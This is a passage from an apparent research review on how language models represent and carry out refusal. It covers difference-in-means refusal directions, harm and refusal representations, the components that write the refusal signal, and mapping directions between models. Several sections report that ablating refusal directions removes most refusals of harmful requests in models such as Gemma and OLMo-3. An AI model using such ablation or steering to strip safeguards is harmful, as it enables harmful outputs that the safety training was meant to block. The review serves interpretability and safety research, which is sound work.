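Removing a direction v is guaranteed to leave the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged only at the point of removal. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along v and 2 along r, and a later layer adds the first component to the second. The component along r normally ends up at 5, but it stays at 2 if v is removed first. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction on 128 harmful requests, using the difference-in-means direction and a perpendicular direction from the gradient search. Removing either direction changed how strongly later activations aligned with the other.

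They therefore defined a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. A search that penalized violations still found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each suppressed refusal better than random vectors, although each further direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, but removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not.

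This result rules out the idea that refusal depends only on the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their penalty covered only the first 90% of the layers, so the independent directions could still affect the same components just before the output. They also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Finally, selecting vectors by their effect can find pathways that the model does not normally use. The team showed that specially optimised text can lower the activation along one of the independent directions, but not that the model relies on that direction for ordinary requests.

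### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared the directions behind eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, covering requests for abilities it lacks and requests that treat it as human. Another two cover requests that are too incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last is over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of a harmless request that sounds dangerous. For each kind, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

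In Gemma, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Estimation noise cannot explain the differences, because directions estimated from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

However, ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of benign prompts, and this alone can raise the cosines between them. Let a and c be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt and b the average for the benign ones, all measured from a common centre. The dot product of the two directions is

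(a − b) · (c − b) = a·c − a·b − b·c + b·b

If a, b and c are perpendicular and have the same length L, the dot product of a − b and c − b is b·b = L². Each difference has length √2 L, so their cosine is L²/(2L²) = 1/2. The directions for two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a cosine of 0.5, so the typical values are not evidence of a shared component. The pattern of high and low values is more informative. Most of the safety directions form one cluster, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.92, and the directions for limits and unclear requests form another.

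The clusters do not seem to reflect the topics of the prompts, since most subjects occur in several categories and the subject of politics and law occurs in all eleven. The team also rewrote prompts to call for a different kind of refusal on the same topic, and rebuilt the directions. In one of six such tests, the number of Gemma's refusals that cited a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three tests produced smaller shifts and two produced none.

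All eleven directions induced refusal, despite their different angles. For six of them, the table shows the share of harmful prompts that Gemma refused, followed by the share of benign prompts it refused.

| Requests used for the direction | Strength 30 | Strength 100 | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 95% / 38% | 100% / 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 92% / 38% | 98% / 88% | Unclear request (76%) |
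| Unsupported abilities | 91% / 38% | 99% / 96% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| General safety | 97% / 59% | 100% / 100% | Safety (100%) |
| Crime | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | Safety (88%) |
| Professional advice | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | Safety (100%) |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At strength 100 the trade-offs are almost bound to match, because the model refuses nearly everything. At strength 30 over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%, but the directions differ mostly in scale. The direction for treating the model as human gave 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal at strength 60, almost the same as the crime direction at strength 30. The model refused more than 90% of harmful prompts in all these settings, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a direction that separates harmful from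 benign requests better than the others.

The stated reasons for refusing depended on the direction, but not in the same way in every model family. Steering Gemma along the direction for treating the model as human always produced refusals that cited a lack of ability. In Llama and Qwen, the corresponding direction most often produced safety refusals.

Removing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested 47 previously refused prompts of each kind. Refusals of hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics fell to zero, but the model still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in each of the four categories for limits and unclear requests. So refusal in Gemma does not depend on this direction alone. The direction is also not specific to safety, since removing it eliminated more than half of the refusals in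 those four categories.

The team's comparison of removal across all eleven directions is harder to interpret. In Gemma, removing any one of them eliminated no more than about 14% of refusals, even though Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed most refusals in the same model with a difference-in-means direction. In Qwen, directions built from five random draws of prompts from all eleven categories eliminated from 17% to 64% of refusals. Because the results vary this much with the draw of prompts, a difference between two categories may only reflect the particular prompts used. The mixed directions also provide less support for a common core than the paper suggests. Its summary reports that they eliminated 70 to 87% of refusals, but the detailed results give averages of 27 to 46%.

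Joad and colleagues looked for that core with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionaries for Gemma held 16,384 features per layer. For each kind of refusal, the team ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. Others appeared in only a few lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Steering along the average of the top ten features for any one kind also induced refusal. On this account, the directions have the same effect because they share most of their top features, while the remaining features change the wording.

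The overlap may make the shared core look larger than it is. Only a few features are active on any prompt, so many of the 16,384 probably score zero for every kind of refusal, and these ties can put the same features at the bottom of each list. A shared feature also may not represent a shared reason to refuse. GPT-4 labelled one feature "Unsupported modality request" from one dataset's prompts but associated it with hate speech and defamation when given all the datasets together. The team also recorded activations only at the token just before the reply. They note that features which reflect the input may appear earlier, so recording only there favours finding what the refusals have in common.

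### How many dimensions control requires

The cones show that several directions can each control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked instead how many directions one must combine to control it fully. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 they built a k-dimensional subspace from 200 contrasting pairs of texts and measured S(k), the share of replies that changed as intended and remained coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

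S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

so that extra dimensions help, or at least do no harm, up to t and make little difference beyond it. Both adding and removing the subspace must meet this condition.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions, because one direction can be enough even if several others would each be enough. The result may not extend to larger reasoning models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found that, in the Qwen3 family, removing one direction had a large effect in the smaller models but only a small one at 8 and 14 billion parameters, and that further directions hardly induced refusal when added.

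Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They instructed the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing those dimensions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. The subspace for safety refusals hardly suppressed the instructed ones.

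This last finding agrees with the removal test in Gemma. It rules out a single direction that every refusal in these two models depends on, at least in the middle third of the layers, where the team removed the subspaces. The evidence that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions is weaker. The activations for safety refusals came from the requests, before the model had replied, but those for instructed refusals came from the end of a finished reply. Activations there may reflect the text just written more than the decision to refuse, so the five dimensions may have failed because they came from the wrong point in the text.

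### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can decline to give a phone number because the number is private or because the person does not exist. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two reasons using 213 sets of four matched requests. Each set contains a request that the model cannot answer, often because it concerns something fictional, and one that it should not answer, such as a request for sensitive information. Each of these has a control with the same topic and wording that the model should answer normally. Because the two kinds of refusal have separate controls, their directions do not share a benign average, which inflated the cosines in the eleven-category study.

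The team tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In these six models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, which was between a quarter and half of the way through the network. In two newer models, the cosine was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B). The two kinds of refusal are therefore unlikely to have entirely separate directions.

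Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence, because it follows from the cosine between them. For two unit vectors with cosine c, each has a component of √((1 + c)/2) along the halfway direction. This would be 0.71 even if the vectors were perpendicular.

However, the two kinds of refusal are not interchangeable. Son and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish refused requests of one kind from their controls, then tested them on the other kind. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They infer that safety refusals rely more on the common component, while knowledge refusals involve more that is specific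 to them. The knowledge probes may instead mainly detect fictional names, which don't help identify dangerous requests. The probes also kept their original threshold, so a general shift in activations between the two sets of requests could lower accuracy even if the direction transferred well.

The part of each direction that is specific to one kind of refusal becomes prominent only in the last layers. In those layers, the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refusing and then specifying the grounds. But the asymmetry between the probes already appears in early layers, so the model seems to distinguish the two cases long before it words the refusal.

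The team scored every attention head in the further-trained models by how much it contributed to the common direction. The five strongest heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but were spread between 12% and 60% of the depth in Gemma. Removing these heads lowered the activation along the common direction more than removing random heads did, and copying their output into runs on control requests raised it. Son and colleagues caution that these results do not identify a complete circuit. The late heads in Llama may only strengthen a decision made in earlier layers, since other experiments place that decision around the middle of the network or before. Even so, the strongest contributions to a similar direction come from different depths in different model families, which counts against a shared mechanism.

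### A common output stage or a blunt test

Different directions may have the same effect on refusal because they all feed into the same later components, which turn various reasons for refusing into a refusal. Alternatively, steering may be too crude to reveal how the directions differ.

The best evidence for a common stage comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026). They obtained refusal vectors by three methods, including difference-in-means, and traced each vector's effect through the connections between later components. About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B and 11% in Llama 3.2 3B were enough to recover 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect. The set of connections that carries a vector's effect is its circuit. The circuits overlapped by about 90%, although the vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. A circuit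 found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large transmitted less than 10%.

This rules out separate downstream routes for the three vectors, but all three vectors concern the refusal of harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues also added them at the same layer and traced only what happened afterwards. The experiment therefore shows how an added vector produces a refusal, but not how the model comes to refuse without one. It also does not show whether the model uses the same connections when it refuses because it lacks knowledge or has been told to refuse.

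Steering cannot determine a direction precisely, though the evidence for this comes from behaviours other than refusal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model. The steering effect changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. If the two vectors have equal length, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the original direction, so a vector 45 degrees away can steer about as well. But the sum still contains the original vector at full strength, and the random part may have no effect. The result therefore does not show that any two directions with the same effect are equivalent.

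The two explanations are compatible. Suppose the output stage responds mainly to one direction u, and two steering vectors each have a cosine of c with u but are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between them is then c². The cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 that Cheng and colleagues found between vectors would correspond to a c of 0.32 to 0.65. In the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues, a cosine of about 0.3 was enough for most of the effect. Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set 85 to 96% of the entries in each vector to zero and keep most of its effect, and that some of the entries that mattered were the same across the three methods. Both findings are consistent with vectors that look different but share one effective component.

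Such a component would explain why steering makes refusal look one-dimensional, but not why removing a safety direction leaves many other refusals intact. Those refusals must reach the output by another route or through parts of the activation that the safety direction doesn't capture. Tracing the circuits for different kinds of refusal at steering strengths where the model does not yet refuse everything would help distinguish these possibilities.

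## What the refusal decision reads and which parts write it

Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector takes effect after it is added to a model. But when a model refuses without intervention, its earlier layers must produce the refusal signal from something in the request. For models to share a mechanism, the same kind of content would have to produce that signal in each one.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

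The usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last marker token before the reply, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

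At each token they located two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless ones, and checked which cluster was closer to accepted harmful requests and which to refused harmless ones. Accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful cluster at the last request token, but closer to the accepted harmless cluster at the last marker token. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seem to track harm at the end of the request and whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

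Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that the last marker token also tracks harm but the model misjudged the exceptions. They therefore ran a steering test to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. After the request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, estimated at the last request token, changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it unchanged.

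The opposite effects show that the two directions are different, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. A direction that makes words like "No" more likely would keep the answer at "No" even if that assessment had shifted. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions is only around 0.1, although directions estimated from different tokens might differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

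Other models show a similar separation. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The model separated harmful from harmless requests best at layer 9, but the change in activations that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before the output. Steering along the harmfulness direction did induce refusals in the models Zhao and colleagues studied, so the link from harm to refusal may be stronger in some models.

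Almost all language models seem to contain information about whether a request is harmful. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples in each of 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, including base models without chat training. On average, the direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 98% of the time. Safety training in each family can therefore build refusal on information the base model already has, which may be one reason refusal directions are so easy to find.

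That information lies along several directions. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed OLMo-3 7B through training and found that the directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but do not converge. Different harm signals therefore appear to lead to much the same refusal direction within a single model, and the same could be true between models.

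### The token before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson tested which content refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The measurements focus on the decision token, the marker between the prompt and the reply. Activations vary along few dimensions there. Their participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of dimensions, is 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 12.8 in GPT-OSS. At the last content token of the same texts, it is 62.8 in OLMo-3, 42.4 in Qwen and 97.3 in Llama. The exact values depend on how the activations are scaled. Giving every dimension the same variance raises OLMo-3's decision-token figure to 20.3, but activations there still vary along far fewer dimensions than in the text before it.

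The refusal direction at this token is largely a product of post-training, at least in OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from the whole training run. The closest counterpart in the base model has a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction (95% interval 0.147 to 0.162). Noise cannot explain this low value, since both estimates have a split-half reliability of 0.99. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the counterpart settled into its final form while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not gradually turning into that direction.

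Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with a moral subspace, the span of three directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones. By the end of pretraining, the subspace's cosine with its final pretrained form reached 0.999. That figure measures change within pretraining, whereas 0.155 compares a base model with a chat model. The moral subspace's base-to-chat cosine is 0.757, because supervised fine-tuning rotates it by about 40 degrees, but this is still well above 0.155. OLMo-3 mostly keeps its moral representation through post-training, while it mostly acquires its refusal direction during post-training.

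### Swapping moral content between matched requests

The main experiment tests whether refusal in OLMo-3 depends on this moral content. It uses pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral standing, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest accounts. A full swap copies one request's content into the run on the other and moves the activation at the decision token along both the refusal direction and a judgment direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts.

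The next step repeats the swap with only part of the content. The moral directions come from pairs of moral and neutral texts, in order of how much the pairs differ along them. If P_k projects an activation onto the first k of these directions, the restricted swap from request A into request B is

x′ = x_B + P_k (x_A − x_B)

and the transfer coefficient is

R(k) = (shift from the restricted swap) / (shift from the full swap)

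with one value for the refusal direction and another for the judgment direction. A value of 1 would mean that the k moral directions carry everything in the swap that matters for that outcome. In a preliminary test on 23 pairs, for example, the full swap moved the activation by −0.083 along the refusal direction, and a swap restricted to the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by −0.028, which gives a coefficient of 0.34. Raising k from 1 to 16 then shows whether more moral content produces more of the effect.

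| Moral directions swapped | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The transferred effect on judgment keeps growing as the swap includes more moral directions, which shows that the extra directions carry relevant content, but the effect on refusal levels off after three. Random directions transfer almost nothing. A single harm direction, estimated from matched harmful and harmless requests, transfers 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all sixteen moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the wider moral content that affects judgment.

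The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, the other two thirds come from content the experiment does not identify. The paired requests differ in vocabulary as well as in harm, so that content could be other aspects of harm or particular words. Harm is the largest identified input to OLMo-3's refusals, but it may not be most of the input.

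The gap between the two curves is also less certain than it appears in the table. The only interval for a difference between judgment and refusal comes from a closely related comparison on the 42 pairs, where the estimate is 0.21 and the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39. By the paper's calculation, resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs. The refusal interval at sixteen directions excludes the judgment value of 0.66, but the paper does not report the uncertainty in that value. The replication with 19 new pairs retested only the refusal curve, since all the judgment values come from the same pairs.

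A separate test suggests that judgment and refusal are somehow connected. Removing the judgment direction at one layer raised OLMo-3's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing any of five random directions changed no decision. Moral judgment may feed into refusal, or the judgment direction may only overlap with something else near the decision.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

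In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of swap gave a very different result. The moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal. So Llama's refusals seem to depend on much of the same moral content as its judgments. The paper reports no intervals for these values.

The Llama figures come from layer 12, because a swap at layer 16, the layer used in the main OLMo-3 experiment, comes too late in Llama. At layer 12, OLMo-3's figures are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10 compared with 0.42 at layer 16. The difference in level between the models, 0.43 for OLMo-3 against 0.85 for Llama, is the better measure of how far they differ.

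Reblitz-Richardson tested whether Llama also depends only on harm but represents it along several directions, by measuring how much a four-dimensional harm subspace overlaps with the moral directions that drive Llama's refusals. The overlap was 0.21, far above chance but no higher than the 0.24 for a subspace built from positive and negative sentiment. Harm alone therefore does not explain the result. Given the overlap with sentiment, the moral directions may partly reflect a more general contrast between good and bad, so it is unclear whether "moral" is the right name for them.

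Removing the refusal direction gives some independent support for the difference. In Llama, removal lowered accuracy on 48 moral-judgment items from 75% to 60% (seven items), while random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, removal did not lower accuracy more than random directions did. One would expect this pattern if Llama's refusal direction carries moral content.

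The swaps suggest that refusal and judgment share far more of their input in Llama than in OLMo-3, but the angles between the two directions don't show this difference. At the decision token, the cosine between the refusal and judgment directions is 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama, both well within the range that chance produces there. Two directions can be perpendicular where researchers measure them and still depend on the same earlier content.

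Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. Sixteen moral directions transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal (0.42 to 0.69), while the harm direction transferred 0.38, so the model's refusals probably depend on more than one harm signal. The figure for judgment was 0.12 higher than for refusal (interval −0.04 to 0.25), but 19 pairs are too few to tell whether Qwen resembles Llama in this respect.

There is no swap result for GPT-OSS. Its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.977 with the harm direction at the end of the request, but the two directions come from overlapping sets of examples, so a high value is almost inevitable. During the model's written reasoning, where the sets overlap less, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm. These correlations do not show that harm causes the refusals.

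### Attention heads and MLPs

Refusal could still share a mechanism across models if the same kinds of component produced it. In OLMo-3, many components produce it together. Reblitz-Richardson scored every attention head by how specifically it writes along the refusal direction at the decision token. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs contribute 38% of what arrives along the refusal direction. In Llama, many heads also write along the refusal direction, and the MLP share is 30%.

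None of the ten strongest heads in OLMo-3 simply copies a harm signal to the decision token. The content that each head reads has a cosine of at most 0.26 with the harm direction. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes separate harm-detection heads and refusal heads. Both findings could hold in the same model, because the heads that respond most to harmful words need not be the ones that write along the refusal direction. The paper identifies detection heads by comparing prompts that differ in one word and selecting the heads whose attention to the harmful word increases most. Some heads would score highest on this test even if the model had no distinct group of detection heads.

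Two papers conflict more directly on whether attention or MLPs contribute more to the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that attention supplies most of this difference, while MLPs write towards refusal on both kinds of request. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared the base and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more to the difference than attention did.

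The two results come from different measurements. Weng and colleagues apply the model's final output matrix to the activation before and after each component, and record how much the component raises the score of refusal words relative to compliance words. By this measure, a median of 64% of the MLP contribution comes from the last quarter of the layers. The other paper measures writing along the refusal direction. Attention could bring the information about harm to the decision token, and late MLPs could then turn the resulting signal into words. An intervention by Weng and colleagues fits this account. Changing the output of earlier attention layers shifted the preference for refusal words, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values undid much more of the shift than restoring the later attention outputs.

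This pattern in 18 models is the best evidence that the mechanism is shared, at least in outline. Post-training also increased the MLP contribution in all 18 pairs but did not systematically make harm easier to detect, which agrees with the finding that OLMo-3 acquires its refusal direction after pretraining.

However, much of this outline may follow from the architecture. Only attention can bring information about harm to the marker tokens, and late MLPs may help choose the first word of the reply whatever the request is about. Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with 16 other sets of words and found that MLPs promoted the refusal words more strongly. This control shows that the late MLPs respond to harm by promoting refusal words in particular, but it doesn't show that other decisions take a different route through the network.

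### Overlap between harm categories

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, examined whether one model uses the same components to refuse different kinds of request. For each of five categories (crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content), they scored the MLP output channels in Llama-3.1-8B by how much each contributes to the difference between refusing and complying, and selected the top 20%. They compared the selections by their Jaccard index, the number of channels in both selections divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.571 across all pairs of categories and ranged from 0.540 to 0.609.

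If two random selections each contain 20% of the channels, they share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all channels on average. Together they cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, so their index is 4/36, or about 0.11. At an index of 0.571, two categories share about 73% of their selected channels, compared with 20% by chance.

The overlap is real, but the method makes it more likely. For every category, Kasliwal and colleagues compared each harmful request followed by a refusal opening with the same request followed by a compliant one, and they drew the openings from the same two lists each time. The scores therefore reflect how the model handles refusal and compliance wording, which is what the categories are most likely to share. The selected channels are concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, where some channels may matter for almost any text. The overlap with channels selected for an unrelated behaviour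 would be a better baseline than 0.11.

Kasliwal and colleagues also tested whether the selected channels matter more than others by training the model to refuse while changing only certain channels. Changing the top-ranked channels raised refusal of harmful requests by about 20 percentage points more, on average, than changing the same number of bottom-ranked ones. But changing the bottom-ranked channels still raised refusals of crime requests from 42% to 65%, so the selection misses some channels that can produce a refusal. The analysis used one random seed and left out attention. The results support a common output stage for several kinds of harm within Llama, like the shared heads found for safety and knowledge refusals, but they don't show whether another model family uses corresponding channels.

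### The GPT-OSS exception

Even the basic method of suppressing refusal with a single direction works poorly in GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson tested three such directions. The one estimated at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and the one estimated at the last token of the reasoning reversed none. The one averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only because the model's text became incoherent.

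Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had more success in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Removing a direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, including GPT-OSS-20B, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Performance on harmless reasoning tasks also typically fell by 5 to 30%. In both studies, a single direction appears to control refusal less cleanly in GPT-OSS than in the models Arditi and colleagues first examined. The size of the effect seems to depend on how researchers estimate the direction and how strictly they exclude damaged text.

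The written reasoning probably explains this. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write five separate lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then sampled five replies from each line. Replies that followed the same reasoning agreed much more than replies to the same request with different reasoning. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete. On requests where the reasoning mattered most, its decision formed gradually over many sentences. Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted arguments could also change the decision. Arguing that a request was harmful turned all seven benign test requests into refusals, and arguing the opposite changed six of ten refusals. Removing a direction from the activations does not erase what the model has already written, so a decision partly written down can still affect the reply.

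Other reasoning models may keep more of the ordinary pattern. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues found that MLPs wrote little towards refusal during the reasoning but a great deal at the start of the answer. The MLPs wrote a similar amount at that point when reasoning was switched off. However, this measure detects refusal words, so it would miss a decision that the model had already expressed in other terms during its reasoning.

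### Similar readouts with different inputs

OLMo-3 and Llama both have a narrow decision token, a refusal direction that lies at a wide angle to moral judgment, and many heads that write along it. If the swap results are right, different content drives refusal in the two models. Similar structure with different content favours a shared linear readout over a shared mechanism, because a shared mechanism requires the same kind of input. The readout is harder to disable in Llama. On one set of harmful requests, removing the refusal direction lowered OLMo-3's refusal rate from 57.5% to zero, but Llama's only from 90% to 47.5%.

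The low dimensionality of activations at the decision token adds little to the case for a shared refusal mechanism. The participation ratio measures all the variation at that token, including variation unrelated to refusal, and moral verdicts pass through the same position. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction does not even seem to be among the few dominant dimensions, since activations vary less along it than along at least 90% of comparison directions. Chat training teaches every model to prepare the start of a reply at this token, which could limit the variation to a few dimensions whatever the model is deciding.

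The case for different inputs is weaker than the case for similar readouts. It rests mainly on one comparison between two models by a single author, with 42 pairs of requests for OLMo-3 and no reported intervals for Llama. The author published the hypotheses and decision rules in advance, which limits the room for choosing a favourable analysis, but did not fix the choice of layer 12 within the suitable range. The outcome measured in the swaps is also a shift along an internal direction, not a change in what the model writes. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a series graded by the user's intent, so there was little refusal behaviour to test.

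Even a confirmed difference could not be attributed to model family, because the four models have different developers, sizes, vocabularies and training methods, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the results cannot separate these influences. Training data alone can make models from different families respond alike. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied a Llama-based and a Qwen-based model that had both learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Opening sentences that led the first to refuse or comply had broadly the same effect on the second. Developers can also try to change what refusal depends on. *HARC* (2026), for example, describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

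A cleaner test would give one base model two kinds of safety training and repeat the swaps at matched stages of the computation, with well over a hundred pairs. If the two versions differed as much as OLMo-3 and Llama do, the inputs to refusal would depend on the training recipe. Transferring a refusal direction between architectures cannot answer this question, because the direction can work at the readout regardless of what content normally drives the readout.

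## Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another

Researchers can test the correspondence claim, the middle rung of the ladder, by carrying a refusal direction from one model to another through a map between their activation spaces. Three studies from 2026 report successful transfers, including one from transformers into a model without attention. The conclusions these transfers support depend largely on which texts the researchers used to fit the map.

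### Fitting a map between two models

The axes of separately trained models are unrelated. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) measured a cosine of only 0.01 between refusal directions from different models before fitting any map between the models.

To fit one, researchers run the same prompts through a source model, which supplies the direction, and a target model, which receives it. Let X_s be the matrix of source activations, with one column per prompt, and X_t the matching matrix for the target. A ridge map is the matrix W that minimises

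‖W X_s − X_t‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term discourages large entries. The solution is

W = X_t X_sᵀ (X_s X_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For a source direction r, this gives W r = X_t c, where c = X_sᵀ (X_s X_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r contains one weight per prompt, so the carried direction is always a weighted sum of the target's activations on the fitting prompts. If half of those prompts are harmful and half harmless, the activations differ strongly along the target's refusal direction, and W r can partly align with that direction even when r is unrelated to refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan carried over random source directions and got cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

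A Procrustes map is stricter. It minimises ‖R X_s − X_t‖² using only matrices R that preserve lengths and angles, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. The solution is

R = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ = X_t X_sᵀ

The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The Procrustes map keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch. It therefore keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, whereas a ridge map can send many source directions towards the same target direction. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a Procrustes map cannot build the target's refusal direction by itself, so they treat a successful rotation as evidence that the two models share a representation.

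### A harm probe outside the transformer

Their source models were two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The main target was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Instead of attention, each of its layers keeps a state h that it updates at every token:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

x_t is the layer's input at token t, and y_t is its output. The model computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the input, and they determine how much each token changes the state and what the layer reads from it. A and D are fixed after training. The other targets were RWKV-6, a recurrent model also without attention, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with attention in 13 of its 81 layers and Mamba-style layers elsewhere.

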